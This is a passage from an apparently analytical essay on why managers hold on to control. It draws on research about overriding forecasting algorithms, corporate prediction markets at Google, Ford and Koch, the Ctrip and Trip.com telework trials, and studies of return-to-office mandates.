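An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do very little to correct a model that is off by 17.5. The people allowed to make it forecast better than those who could not adjust the model, mainly because the override persuaded more of them to use the model. Narayandas and Zhang's advice to offer managers override rights may well work for the same reason, by making managers more willing to accept the model. An override this small would be close to worthless as safety oversight.

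The preference isn't specific to machines, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. People don't always distrust algorithms, either. In the same researchers' earlier work, most people chose the algorithm until they had seen it make mistakes, and Logg, Minson and Moore argue in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The percentages could also be quite different today, because these experiments are several years old and used a formula with a stated average error. People using a current AI system seldom know how often it is wrong on their task, but they can ask it to explain itself or try again.

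### How a company prediction market works

A prediction market inside a firm lets employees trade on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. Suppose a share pays one unit of play money if it does and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.50 then corresponds to a forecast of roughly 50%. An engineer who knows that testing is behind, and puts the chance at 30%, can expect to profit by selling shares until the price falls to 0.30. Colleagues can then see the 30% forecast without the engineer having to tell a manager that the project is late.

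With few traders, the engineer might find nobody to buy. The software that Ford and Koch Industries used solved this with an automated trader that always quotes a price, following a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.50, the price is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b)),

where q is the number of shares that employees have bought, minus those they have sold, and b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. If b is 100, the engineer has to sell 84.7 shares to bring the price down to 0.30, and receives 33.6 units for them. At a 30% chance of an on-time launch, the expected payout is 25.4 units, which leaves an expected profit of 8.2. If the launch is on time after all, the engineer loses about 51.

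If a company prediction market forecasts better than managers do, it reduces their control, because they lose some of their power to decide what the firm officially expects.

### Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) examined trading at three firms. They named the third firm in the 2013 draft as Koch, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials, but kept it anonymous in the version published in 2015.

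Google opened its markets to all employees and used them mostly to forecast whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. It showed the prices on its intranet home page and offered $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Ford invited staff in relevant departments to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models and to predict which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch selected 58 employees to forecast commodity prices, economic statistics and political events, and 57 took part. It offered no money but publicized the best traders.

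The markets forecast better than the available experts at all three firms. At Ford, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's specialist sales forecaster. Because that measure squares each miss, the typical miss was only about 13% smaller. The sample was also small, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. At Google, the organizers asked an expert, such as the responsible product manager, to divide the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely. First-day market prices were more accurate than the forecasts implied by those ranges. This comparison may overstate the market's advantage, since a product manager setting ranges for a trading game might not have tried as hard as Ford's specialist did.

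Employees were too optimistic about Google's goals and about Ford's new features. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that newly hired Google staff leaned towards optimism, and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price was rising. People trading on their own team's project, or a friend's, were also more likely to take the optimistic side, but they made only about 10% of the trades. More experienced traders profited by betting against the optimism. By the end of the period studied, the biases had disappeared from Google's markets and Ford's sales markets.

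Cowgill helped create Google's markets while working there, so he is not a disinterested source. But he has not presented them as a general success, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* cites his work for the view that corporate prediction markets have a mixed record.

### Why firms stop using them

The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that corporate prediction markets work well. Hanson replied that this depends on what "worked" means, because the companies that ran them had discontinued them (reported on the blog Information Transfer Economics, 2015). Hanson attributes this to the markets embarrassing managers or constraining their decisions. A manager who has promised a launch in June does not want colleagues to see a price of 0.30 in April. If the launch then fails, everyone knows the manager was warned, and the manager cannot blame bad luck as easily. A manager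 who wants to continue an unpopular project must also argue against a public number.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz recount an episode at Google in which a prediction market embarrassed management but did not provoke the expected reaction. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had been betting heavily against it. One of Google's senior executives told a company-wide meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", which got a laugh. He then announced changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. But a joke like this is easier for a top executive to make than for a middle manager whose promotion depends on the project. Google had also missed the goal six times already, so the market price added little to what people at the meeting knew.

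Thin trading is one alternative explanation. Ford's average participant made only 10 trades, compared with 48 at Google and 220 at Koch. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a firm must either restrict who can trade on a sensitive project or leave the project out. Google left some out, although its markets still covered more than 60% of its quarterly goals. Thin trading could cause employees to lose interest, but it is a less convincing reason for the three firms to have given up on accuracy, since their markets forecast well despite it.

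The work a prediction market requires looks too small to explain much. If each trade took ten minutes, Google's average trader spent one working day on all 48 trades. Someone also has to write the questions, settle the results and keep colleagues interested, and a group of Google employees started their market as a side project. A market that depends on volunteers can end when they change jobs, whatever managers think of it.

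Legal worries affected how the markets operated. Ford, for example, could not offer prizes to participants outside the United States. Koch avoided this problem by offering no prizes, so firms could still run markets despite the law on prizes. A company might also worry that a price visible to thousands of employees gives them inside information about its sales.

The strongest alternative to Hanson's explanation is that the forecasts were not very useful. A better forecast helps a firm only if it changes a decision. Ford could use sales forecasts to plan production, and in 2011 it said that trading had led it to decide against a built-in bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. But public futures markets already provided forecasts for some of Koch's questions, such as the price of crude oil. Knowing that a project has a 30% chance of finishing on time is also of little use if nobody can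 speed it up or cancel it.

Knowing when firms closed their markets would help to separate these explanations. If Hanson is right, firms should tend to close a market after it has correctly forecast something awkward for a powerful manager. If the cause is low value, they should close it after it has been wrong, or after a period when nobody acted on its prices. If the cause is thin trading, the number of trades should fall well before the market closes. A firm could also run an experiment, choosing at random whether the prices for each project are shown only to its manager or to the whole company. Managers who fear embarrassment should accept private prices but resist public ones, while those who care only about the quality of the forecast should welcome both.

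Koch provides a weak test of this kind. Its markets began in March 2008 and were still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote their draft in September 2013. Nobody at Koch was responsible for the unemployment rate or the result of a presidential election, so the prices were unlikely to embarrass anyone there. The markets' long life fits Hanson's explanation, but it also fits the others, because a senior manager backed the markets and their traders were very active. If Koch later stopped its markets, as Hanson's reply implies, embarrassment is an unlikely reason.

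Hanson's explanation is plausible, and it fits Google's markets better than it fits Koch's because Google's traders were judging their colleagues' promises. But the evidence from these firms does not show that managers shut down a useful market to protect themselves. The closures can be explained about as well by the markets' low value, without assuming that anyone acted against the firm's interest.

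### From students to managers

Managers answer to owners and their firms have competitors, which should make them less willing to pay for control than a student in Zurich, who faces neither pressure. But keeping a decision usually costs a manager much less, because the firm bears most of the loss. Participants in the quiz experiment gave up 62 cents to $1.19 of their own money to keep a decision. If a manager with a 5% share of profit, like the one in the earlier approval example, personally gave up the same amount, the firm would lose between $12 and $24.

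Owners can limit the damage by linking pay to results or by moving the decision to someone else, but only if they can see the loss. An overpriced purchase appears in the accounts, but the profit missed by ignoring a forecast or failing to deploy an AI agent does not. Competition has a similar weakness, since a firm suffers for refusing a better method only if rivals adopt it.

A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gives some idea of what requiring approval can cost a working organization. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Best, Bandiera and colleagues worked with the provincial government to shift authority from monitors to procurement officers. Greater autonomy reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality, and the effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. But a government has no competitors, and the experiment doesn't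 show whether the monitors enjoyed having authority. The government may have given it to them to prevent corruption.

Another difficulty is that managers may want control for different reasons than experimental subjects do. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan designed to distinguish a desire for power from desires for independence and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Managers already depend on other people's work, and approving it looks more like power than self-reliance. The experiments may therefore better explain why a professional refuses to let an AI system do a task than why a manager insists on approving what it does. People who like power may also be more likely to become managers, and a sample of students would miss this.

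The finding most likely to carry over is that people give up control more readily when they stand to gain more from it. In the card game, 35.5%, 42.7% and 56.5% of principals delegated in versions where the predicted gain from delegating was about 3%, 10% and 17%, respectively. Quiz participants almost always backed their partner when the partner was clearly more likely to be right. A prediction market that reduces the typical forecasting error by 13% offers a modest gain, which even a mild attachment to control could outweigh. If managers treat AI the same way, they will hold on to decisions longest where its advantage is small or hard to measure.

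## Telework trials and managers' doubts before and during the pandemic

For almost fifty years, the advantage of working from home was hard to measure. Its supporters argued that it would save money and stop staff from leaving, but few employers tested this and most allowed little of it. Managers often said that they needed to see people working. Some may have liked being in charge of a full office, while others expected unseen staff to do less. Managers who wrongly expected less work should change their minds after seeing staff work well at home, but those who simply like control have no reason to object less. Two randomized trials at one Chinese company provide some evidence that helps to separate these motives.

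### From a 1970s pilot to 2019

Jack Nilles, an aerospace engineer, moved to the University of Southern California in 1972 to study whether telecommunications could replace commuting. In Archives of IT's *Jack Nilles Full Interview Transcript* (2022), he recalls recruiting a national insurance company that was losing about a third of its clerical staff in downtown Los Angeles every year. For nine months, the company let some of them work at small offices near their homes. Working at home was not yet practical because a computer terminal would have occupied a phone line all day to send 30 characters a second. A minicomputer in the local office collected the day's typing and sent it to the company's mainframe overnight, while couriers carried the paper documents.

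Nilles estimated that the company would gain $4 million to $5 million a year by continuing. It had more than 2,000 employees, according to The Conversation, so the gain would have been roughly $2,000 per employee. The company refused because, Nilles says in the 2022 interview, it feared that a union would organize the suburban offices one at a time. A few months later, a planner at the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, told him that telecommuting was a terrible idea because scattered workers would be too hard to organize. In a shorter account, Nilles says that the company's president dropped the program because of its "radical nature". Both explanations come from Nilles, whose proposal was rejected, but neither is about watching clerks work. Like General Electric at Lynn, the insurer may have been protecting its bargaining position, possibly for good financial reasons.

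Technology soon became a smaller obstacle. With the personal computers that became available in the early 1980s, an employee could store a day's work and send it in about twenty minutes. Even so, the share of Americans who worked mainly from home rose only from 0.75% in 1980 to 2.4% in 2010, according to figures cited in *Does Working from Home Work* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2015). Part-time telework was more common, but in a 2014 IBM survey of English-speaking countries, only 9% of employees teleworked at all.

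In 1996, the US government planned to have 160,000 federal employees working remotely at least some of the time by 2002, according to Government Executive's *That Time Even Minimum Telework Was Viewed With Wonder and Fear*. In 2003, the number was a little over 100,000, or 4% of the workforce, although more than 750,000 were eligible. Congress's auditors reported that some supervisors kept staff out of the scheme because they "did not believe that employees were working unless they could see them". In the Los Angeles Times' *Attitude Adjustment* (1994), Nilles also said that managers feared losing control over their workers. He warned that supervisors who had telework forced on them would be "incredibly ingenious at sabotaging it".

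But telework also cost money, and some federal agencies were unwilling to pay for equipment in employees' homes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Synergism of Telecommuting and Office Automation* follows a 150-person marketing company in New Jersey that equipped its twenty salespeople to work remotely in 1995. The company had to upgrade its network, set up secure remote access and write new software. After savings on office space, this cost $25,540 per teleworker in the first year. By 1998, when most of the network was in place, adding another teleworker cost $1,190. The cost of equipment and security could therefore explain why a firm refused telework in 1995, but it explains a refusal less well once the firm has a modern network.

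Middle managers at the same company worried about losing control. The salespeople already had quotas, but managers thought a missed quota would reveal a problem too late. They made the salespeople account for 37.5 hours a week in time-tracking software. Although the managers could no longer see their staff, they now had a detailed record of the salespeople's work and far more control than before.

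Other employers worried about coordination or abuse. When Yahoo ended its telework program in 2013, its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, argued that people collaborate and innovate better face to face. The following year, the US Patent and Trademark Office, which had won praise for its telework program, faced allegations that remote staff overstated their hours. A manager could have either concern without wanting control for its own sake.

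### The Ctrip call-centre trial

Ctrip, China's largest travel agency, had a call centre in Shanghai where office rents were rising and about half the staff left each year. Its senior managers thought home working might help with both problems, but worried that their mostly young employees would shirk. In the office, team leaders walked the aisles to monitor people and help with difficult bookings. The managers had no Chinese example to follow, and in the US, JetBlue's call-centre staff all worked from home while American Airlines allowed none of its own to.

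Of 994 employees in Ctrip's airfare and hotel departments, 503 volunteered for a trial, and 249 of these qualified by having six months at the firm, broadband, and a private room to work in. James Liang, the company's co-founder and chairman, drew a ball from an urn in public to decide who would work from home, and the draw selected employees with even-numbered birthdays. They worked four of their five weekly shifts at home, while the others stayed in the office. Both groups had the same hours, equipment and pay system, and a central server sent them their calls. The trial lasted nine months, from December 2010 to August 2011.

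Bloom and colleagues found that the home workers answered 13% more calls. About 9 points of the increase came from more minutes on the phone, because they started punctually, took shorter breaks and had fewer sick days. The rest came from handling more calls per minute, which the employees attributed to the quiet. Quality did not fall, as measured by the share of calls that produced an order and by an outside team's scores for a random 1% of calls. During the trial, 17% of the home group left the company, compared with 35% of the office group.

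The results for promotion were less encouraging. By September 2012, 17 people in the home group and 23 in the office group had won a promotion or a more advanced role. This difference could be due to chance, but the home workers had performed better, so they should have been promoted more often. Among employees with equal performance, working from home reduced the promotion rate by about half, although the statistical evidence is weak. Team leaders may have overlooked people they rarely saw. Home workers may also have missed the chance to develop a manager's skills, or avoided promotion because it meant returning to the office.

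After the trial, Ctrip let eligible employees choose where to work. According to the paper, about half the home group returned to the office, although a note to one of its tables gives the number as only 27 of the 110 still employed. About two thirds of the office group chose to stay there, though all of them had originally volunteered to work from home. Loneliness was the main reason people gave. Those who had performed worse at home were more likely to return, which raised the productivity advantage of home working to 22%.

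Ctrip estimated that each home worker saved it about $1,900 a year: $1,400 in office and equipment costs, $260 from lower staff turnover and $230 from better performance. Even if home workers had performed no better, the company would have saved about $1,660 on each.

Without a control group, Ctrip's managers could easily have concluded that home working reduced output. Business slowed during the trial, and the home workers produced less than they had before. Only the comparison with the office group showed that home working had helped. Ctrip had first considered a simple pilot with no random assignment, and sceptics at the company could have cited its results against home working in good faith.

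Bloom and colleagues asked the senior managers why Ctrip had not adopted such a profitable practice earlier, and found two reasons. First, Ctrip would bear the whole cost of experimenting, but rivals would copy a success and compete away much of the profit. Second, the senior managers had limited bonuses and few shares, so they would gain little if the trial succeeded, and a failure could damage their careers. Liang, who owned a lot of shares and had no such career worries, played a major part in persuading them.

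In terms of the earlier model of an approval step, these managers had a small share of the firm's profit, s, and a private reason to avoid change. That reason was fear of blame, and it need not have involved a wish to keep their authority. An outsider who saw only that they hadn't adopted home working could easily have mistaken this fear for a desire for control.

The trial is also a limited test of managers' willingness to give up control, because they could no longer see their staff but kept most other means of control. Ctrip's software recorded calls and breaks, and nearly half of an employee's pay was a bonus based mainly on the number of calls and orders. Managers have more to fear from home working when they cannot easily count what employees produce.

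### The hybrid trial at Trip.com

In 2021 Ctrip, by then renamed Trip.com, began a trial with engineers and with marketing and finance staff, whose work is harder to measure. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports the results for 1,612 graduate employees, including 395 managers. From August 2021 to January 2022, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come in all five days.

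The company first asked for volunteers, and only 518 people came forward. Executives suspected that employees were afraid of looking unambitious, so in September they included everyone else. The non-volunteers who had the option worked from home on about 40% of the permitted days, which suggests that many had wanted to but had been reluctant to ask.

The quit rate was 7.2% in the office group and 4.8% in the hybrid group, which is one third lower. Performance reviews over the next two years showed no difference between the groups. The researchers ruled out an effect of more than half a point on a five-point scale, and none of their confidence intervals extends beyond 0.15 of a point. They also found no effect on the amount of code that engineers wrote. Bloom and colleagues' first draft, from July 2022, reported an 8% increase in lines of code, but later versions did not.

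Trip.com offered hybrid working to all its employees in February 2022, so the last three of the four reviews in the two-year period mostly compare people who had the same right to hybrid working. Those reviews could reveal lasting damage from the six-month trial, but not how two years of hybrid working compares with two years in the office.

*How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2022), the working paper that preceded the published article, estimates that people worked about two hours less on a day at home, and made up part of this on other days and by taking less time off. A manager who expected shorter hours at home would have been right, but performance reviews did not show the harm that such a manager might have feared.

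### Managers' forecasts before and after

Many of Trip.com's managers had worried that employees would underperform at home. According to the working paper, this was the main obstacle to hybrid working and the reason executives ran a trial before deciding on a policy. Managers were also less willing to volunteer, and used their home days less when they had them. The published figures show how they differed from other staff:

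| | Managers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered at the start | 22% | 35% |
| Expected effect on own productivity, before the trial | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| Expected effect on own productivity, after the trial | +1.0% | +1.6% |
| Quit during the trial, office group | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Quit during the trial, hybrid group | 3.1% | 5.3% |

Managers began with a negative view of hybrid working and ended with a slightly positive one, which was not statistically different from other staff's view. Hybrid working did not make managers less likely to quit, so they may have valued it less for themselves than other staff did. The working paper reported that hybrid working made managers more likely to quit, but the published figures show almost no difference.

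A rough calculation suggests that a manager who believed the forecast of a 2.6% fall in output could have opposed hybrid working purely in the company's interest. Trip.com put the cost of replacing an employee at about $20,000. The quit rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in six months, which would save about $960 per employee over a year. Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate that losing a graduate costs about half that person's annual salary, which would put the salary here at about $40,000. If everyone produced 2.6% less, and their output was worth what they earned, the company would lose about $1,040 per employee, slightly more than it would save from fewer resignations.

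Trip.com's managers expected hybrid working to hurt productivity, but became more positive after experiencing it. That fits a mistaken belief better than a fixed taste for control, because managers who were using productivity as an excuse would have had little reason to drop the excuse. In the Zurich card game, by contrast, principals often kept control even though their own estimates implied that they would earn more by delegating.

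But the survey asked managers about their own productivity, and they had worried mainly about their staff. It also did not ask whether they liked having staff at home. A manager could accept that home working did no harm and still prefer to have everyone in the office. The executive committee decided the policy, so line managers never had to reveal such a preference by approving or refusing it.

It is also unclear what changed their minds. Optimism rose about as much among employees in the office group as among those in the hybrid group. The office group may have learned from watching colleagues, as Bloom et al. suggest, but attitudes could have been improving for unrelated reasons. Some managers may have given the answer they thought the company wanted, although the final survey was anonymous.

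Both trials took place at the same company, and Liang, its chairman during both, co-wrote the two studies. The researchers say the company did not fund their work or screen the results. Still, a chairman willing to run a randomized trial of a policy and act on the result is probably unusual. Managers elsewhere might see no comparable evidence, or might work for someone who ignores it.

### The forced trial of 2020

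The Ctrip trial did not persuade most employers. In 2019, Americans worked only about 5% to 7% of their paid days at home. Lockdowns raised this share to nearly 60% in the spring of 2020. It then fell, but only to about 28% by mid-2023, and WFH Research (2026) puts it at about 26% in July 2026. Survey estimates differ, partly because surveys define working from home differently. After adjusting for these differences, *Measuring Work from Home* estimates that Americans worked from home on a quarter of paid workdays in 2025.

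After decades of pilot projects, Nilles concluded that managers changed their behaviour only when the pandemic left them no alternative. He had seen something similar after earthquakes in California, when people started working remotely immediately and some never returned full-time.

The lockdowns also removed both obstacles that Ctrip's senior managers had described. Nobody risked a career by proposing home working when the office was closed, and since rival firms were running the same experiment, a firm did not have to worry that they would copy its own for free. Firms had to pay for equipment and remote access immediately, but after that an extra day at home cost them little.

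The increase may have lasted because employees had learned how much they valued remote work and many could move to an employer that allowed it, even if managers had not come to like it. In 2022 Nilles told Archives of IT that staff who threatened to leave outnumbered bosses who wanted everyone back. Employers still allow less remote work than employees want. Every major demographic group in *Measuring Work from Home* wanted more home working than it had, and some firms have tried to reduce it further with return-to-office mandates.

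## Return-to-office mandates after the pandemic

Managers who refused telework in the 1990s were mostly guessing at its effects. By 2022, many had seen their own staff work from home for two years, so a return-to-office mandate was a better-informed choice. If a firm issued one after remote work had gone well, a desire for control would be a more plausible explanation than it was for the refusals in the 1990s.

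Chief executives who ordered staff back to the office said they were acting in the firm's interest. Zillman (2026) collects their reasons in *Fortune 500 bosses demanding staff return to the office share one trait*. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote that people invent things and learn from one another more easily in person. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, who derided remote work as "management by Hollywood Squares", cited mentoring and company culture. Many employees suspect that the real purpose is control. A mandate might also give executives someone to blame for bad results, or push people to resign so that the firm can avoid layoffs.

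### How strict the mandates are

Most early return-to-office policies allowed some remote work. For *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies*, Flynn, Ghent and Nair (2024) searched news reports and company filings for the policies of firms in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Between March 2020 and June 2023, 800 of these firms announced a policy. In their first announcement, 64% chose a hybrid week, 9% wanted most staff in the office five days a week, and 11% let most staff work remotely all the time. Only 6% left the decision to lower-level managers.

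Some employers have since become stricter. In a June 2026 article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, Adam Grant, Marissa Shandell and Courtney Elliott write that a third of US companies have forced everyone back full time. Actual attendance has changed less. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the previous year 62% of full-time US employees worked entirely on site, many of them in jobs that can't be done from home, while 26% split their week between home and the workplace and 12% were fully remote. Workers with a four-year degree spent 37% of their paid days at home in 2022, 33% in 2025 and 31% so far in 2026.

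Counts of people entering offices show the same slow rise. Office visits in the first half of 2026 were 6% higher than a year earlier but 31.2% below 2019, according to Commercial Observer's *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* (2026). Kastle, a security company that records badge swipes, reported average occupancy of 56.3% across ten cities for one week in December 2025, a post-pandemic record. Two years earlier the figure was just under 50%, according to Thier's *Bosses are using RTO mandates as a way to ‘blame employees’* (2024).

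Employees also come to the office about one day a week less than their employer's policy requires, according to *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026). An executive who issued a mandate to assert authority would presumably want it enforced, although the line managers who would have to enforce it may not.

### Which firms issued mandates

The best-known evidence for a control motive comes from *Return-to-Office Mandates* (Ding and Ma, 2023). According to an article reposted on Downes.ca, Ding and Ma compared 137 S&P 500 firms that issued mandates with 320 that clearly did not, between June 2019 and January 2023. Firms were more likely to issue a mandate if their shares had performed poorly before staff could return, or if their chief executive was male or powerful. Ding and Ma measured power by dividing the chief executive's total pay by the average pay of the firm's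 four highest-paid executives. Firms were less likely to issue a mandate if institutions such as hedge funds and endowments owned more of their shares.

Ding and Ma estimated the effects of mandates using difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed at firms with a mandate and at firms without one over the same period. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if there had been no mandates. They used ratings from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. After a mandate, employees gave lower ratings for overall job satisfaction, work-life balance, senior management and corporate culture. Their ratings of matters unrelated to the mandate did not change, so general discontent probably does not explain the drop. The firms' financial performance and market value did not change significantly.

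Ding and Ma describe these results as consistent with managers using mandates to reassert control and to make employees a scapegoat for poor performance. They infer the motive from the kinds of firms that issued mandates, since they could not observe what any chief executive wanted. Other motives fit the same pattern. Executives facing a falling share price might have wanted a quiet way to cut staff, or might have believed that remote work was doing damage. High relative pay may indicate that a chief executive could impose a preference on the firm, but not the reason for that preference.

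Ma also told Thier that if managers issued mandates to make the firm more valuable, those who owned more of it should have issued them more often. Ding and Ma did not find this. The result is evidence against a profit motive, but it does not show that the motive was control. In the earlier model of an approval step, a manager's share of profit affects the decision only if the decision changes profit. If a mandate makes little difference to profit, any private motive could lead a manager to issue one, including fear of blame or a preference for familiar routines.

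The financial result also doesn't show that mandates are useless. A hypothetical firm might spend 30% of its revenue on pay, with half of that going to people who could work from home. If a mandate raised those people's output by 2%, the firm would gain about 0.3% of revenue. Large firms' results vary by much more than this from year to year, so Ding and Ma could easily have missed such a gain, or an equally large loss.

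Flynn and colleagues also found that larger firms and firms led by older or male chief executives set stricter rules, even after controlling for industry and city. Firms in cities with expensive office space allowed more remote work, as expected if they were weighing costs, but rents predicted policies less consistently than firm and leader characteristics did. Investors did not react significantly to the announcements. The researchers say this could mean that firms had chosen well, or that neither firms nor investors knew the best policy.

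An older chief executive might value authority more, or might believe that people learn by sitting near colleagues because they learned that way themselves. Remote work also differs only modestly with the chief executive's age. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home*, found that employees worked from home an average of 1.4 days a week if their chief executive was under 30, and 1.1 days if the chief executive was 60 or older.

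### Narcissism among leaders

Shandell, Elliott and Grant tried to measure the motive more directly in three studies over six years. Canadian HR Reporter's *Narcissistic leaders more likely to resist remote work* reports that their peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. Sander's academic summary, *‘Narcissist’ bosses are more likely to oppose work from home*, describes the samples.

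The first study covered 259 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers could not give them a personality test, so they used signs of narcissism from earlier research: the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, the size of the signature, and pay relative to the second-highest-paid executive. In 2020 and 2021, chief executives who scored higher on these measures were more critical of working from home in their public statements.

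In the second study, 359 leaders completed a questionnaire on narcissism and other traits and gave their views on remote and hybrid work. More narcissistic leaders were more opposed to such work, regardless of how much they trusted their employees or liked being around people.

The third study was an experiment with 546 leaders. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to read about successful, self-centred chief executives and reflect on how a bold, assertive ego had helped Steve Jobs at Apple and Larry Ellison at Oracle. These leaders then expressed more opposition to remote work than the control group did.

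The finding about trust helps distinguish a control motive from a fear of shirking. Managers who oppose home working because they expect staff to slack off should report trusting their staff less, unless they are reluctant to admit distrust in a survey.

Other parts of the research are less convincing. The pay ratio it treats as a sign of narcissism is very similar to the one Ding and Ma treat as a sign of power, so the two studies may partly be describing the same pattern. The first study measured what chief executives said, not what they ordered. Sander writes that the reading in the experiment praised leaders who put their instincts above other people's input. That could make ignoring employees' wishes about where to work seem like good leadership, without making anyone more narcissistic. The researchers' own article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and with 546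 participants even a fairly small shift can be statistically significant.

Shandell and colleagues argue that narcissistic leaders resist remote work because it threatens their power and status. Power over staff is close to what labour process theorists mean by managerial control, but status is not. A leader may want admiration from staff without caring who approves invoices. The research is therefore better evidence that some leaders benefit personally from a full office than that they want to direct the work.

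### Departures after mandates

If firms issue mandates to make people resign, resignations should rise. In *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 54 large technology and finance firms that issued mandates between 2020 and 2023. They followed more than three million employees through online career profiles. After a mandate, turnover rose by an average of 13% to 14%. The increase was nearly three times as large for women as for men. Skilled employees left at higher rates than less skilled ones, and middle and senior managers left at higher rates than junior staff.

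The firms also found it harder to replace people. The average vacancy stayed open for 63 days instead of 51, and the hiring rate fell by 17%. Among those who left, the share who took a job at the same or a lower rank rose from 41.6% to 46.4%, so some seem to have given up advancement for flexibility.

These numbers provide only limited support for the hidden-layoffs explanation. At a firm of 10,000 people that normally loses 1,000 a year, a 13.5% increase in departures means 135 more, or 1.35% of the workforce. An executive who needed to cut a tenth of the staff could not rely on a mandate to do it, and would lose people the firm wanted to keep. The fall in hiring might mean that firms were willing to shrink, but a firm trying to shrink would more likely cancel a vacancy than leave it open for an extra 12 days.

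*Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024) examines mandates at Microsoft, SpaceX and Apple, and estimates that employees' average seniority and length of service fell. It measures the effects for only one quarter because later layoffs made the mandates' effects hard to isolate. After its mandate took effect in April 2022, Microsoft kept adding staff at every level of seniority, at about the same rate as comparable firms, so it was probably not trying to shrink its workforce.

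Some mandates are meant to make people leave. Fortune (2024) describes Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy's proposal to end remote work for US federal employees in the hope that many would quit. A government that finds it hard to dismiss people has more reason to use this method than an American company, which can usually lay people off if it will pay severance and accept bad publicity.

The departure of managers also complicates the control explanation. If a mandate restores managers' control over their staff, managers should be the least likely to resign over it. They may have left because they had better offers elsewhere. But a company-wide mandate also reduces managers' own authority, since a team leader who was content with remote staff can no longer let them work remotely. A chief executive who issues a mandate may be gaining control at the expense of middle managers, much as General Electric's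 headquarters did when it overruled the local managers at Lynn.

### What working apart costs

Some research supports the chief executives' stated reasons. *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) studied more than 10,000 skilled employees of an Asian IT services company who moved home at the start of the pandemic. The employees worked longer hours but produced slightly less, so their output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. They also spent more time in meetings and received less coaching. The move coincided with lockdowns and school closures, which may have caused some of the fall in productivity.

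Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) avoided that problem in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* by randomly assigning data-entry workers in India to work either at home or in an office. Those at home were 18% less productive. About two thirds of the gap appeared on the first day, and the rest developed because the office workers learned faster. After allowing for differences in who chose remote work, Emanuel and Harrington (cited by Flynn and colleagues) likewise found that remote call-centre workers handled fewer calls than on-site workers. Ctrip's home workers handled more calls, but they were experienced volunteers who still spent one shift a week in the office.

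Distance can also reduce training. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code (reported in Lambert and Schindler 2026, *The Broken Ladder*). Younger and newer engineers gained most. Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues, so the firm gave up some immediate output for better-trained staff later.

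Lambert and Schindler argue that firms have responded to these training costs by hiring fewer juniors. In their model, each junior takes up a fraction of a senior colleague's time and becomes a senior by learning on the job. Remote work increases that fraction and slows learning. For example, if a junior needs a tenth of a senior's time in the office but a sixth at home, one senior can support ten juniors in the office but only six remotely.

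Lambert and Schindler tested whether remote work reduced junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations where remote work is common with those where it is rare. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points among financial analysts relative to construction carpenters. Many economists have blamed generative AI for the decline in junior hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the same ones that allow remote work (rank correlation 0.77). When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

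It is difficult to separate two closely related influences, but the researchers got similar results when they looked at firms and regions that had actually adopted remote work. If they are right, part of the harm from remote work would be a shortage of experienced staff years later. Ding and Ma's financial data end in January 2023, which is too early to tell whether mandates help prevent this.

Most of this research compares remote work with office work or with close physical proximity, so it offers little evidence on whether a firm with a hybrid schedule should demand five days in the office. In the hybrid trial at Trip.com, employees who worked from home two days a week showed no loss of performance. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Aksoy and others in which a single office day per month made staff more productive than fully remote work did. A firm worried about training therefore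 has good reason to require some attendance, but the fourth and fifth days probably add much less than the first.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Main purpose of the mandate | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Control | Refuse exceptions even to people who work alone and whose output it can measure |
| Blame | Tell investors that remote work caused its poor results |
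| Hidden layoffs | Leave posts empty, and relax the rule once enough people have gone |
| Coordination and training | Bring teammates in on the same days, and exempt people who gain nothing from being there |

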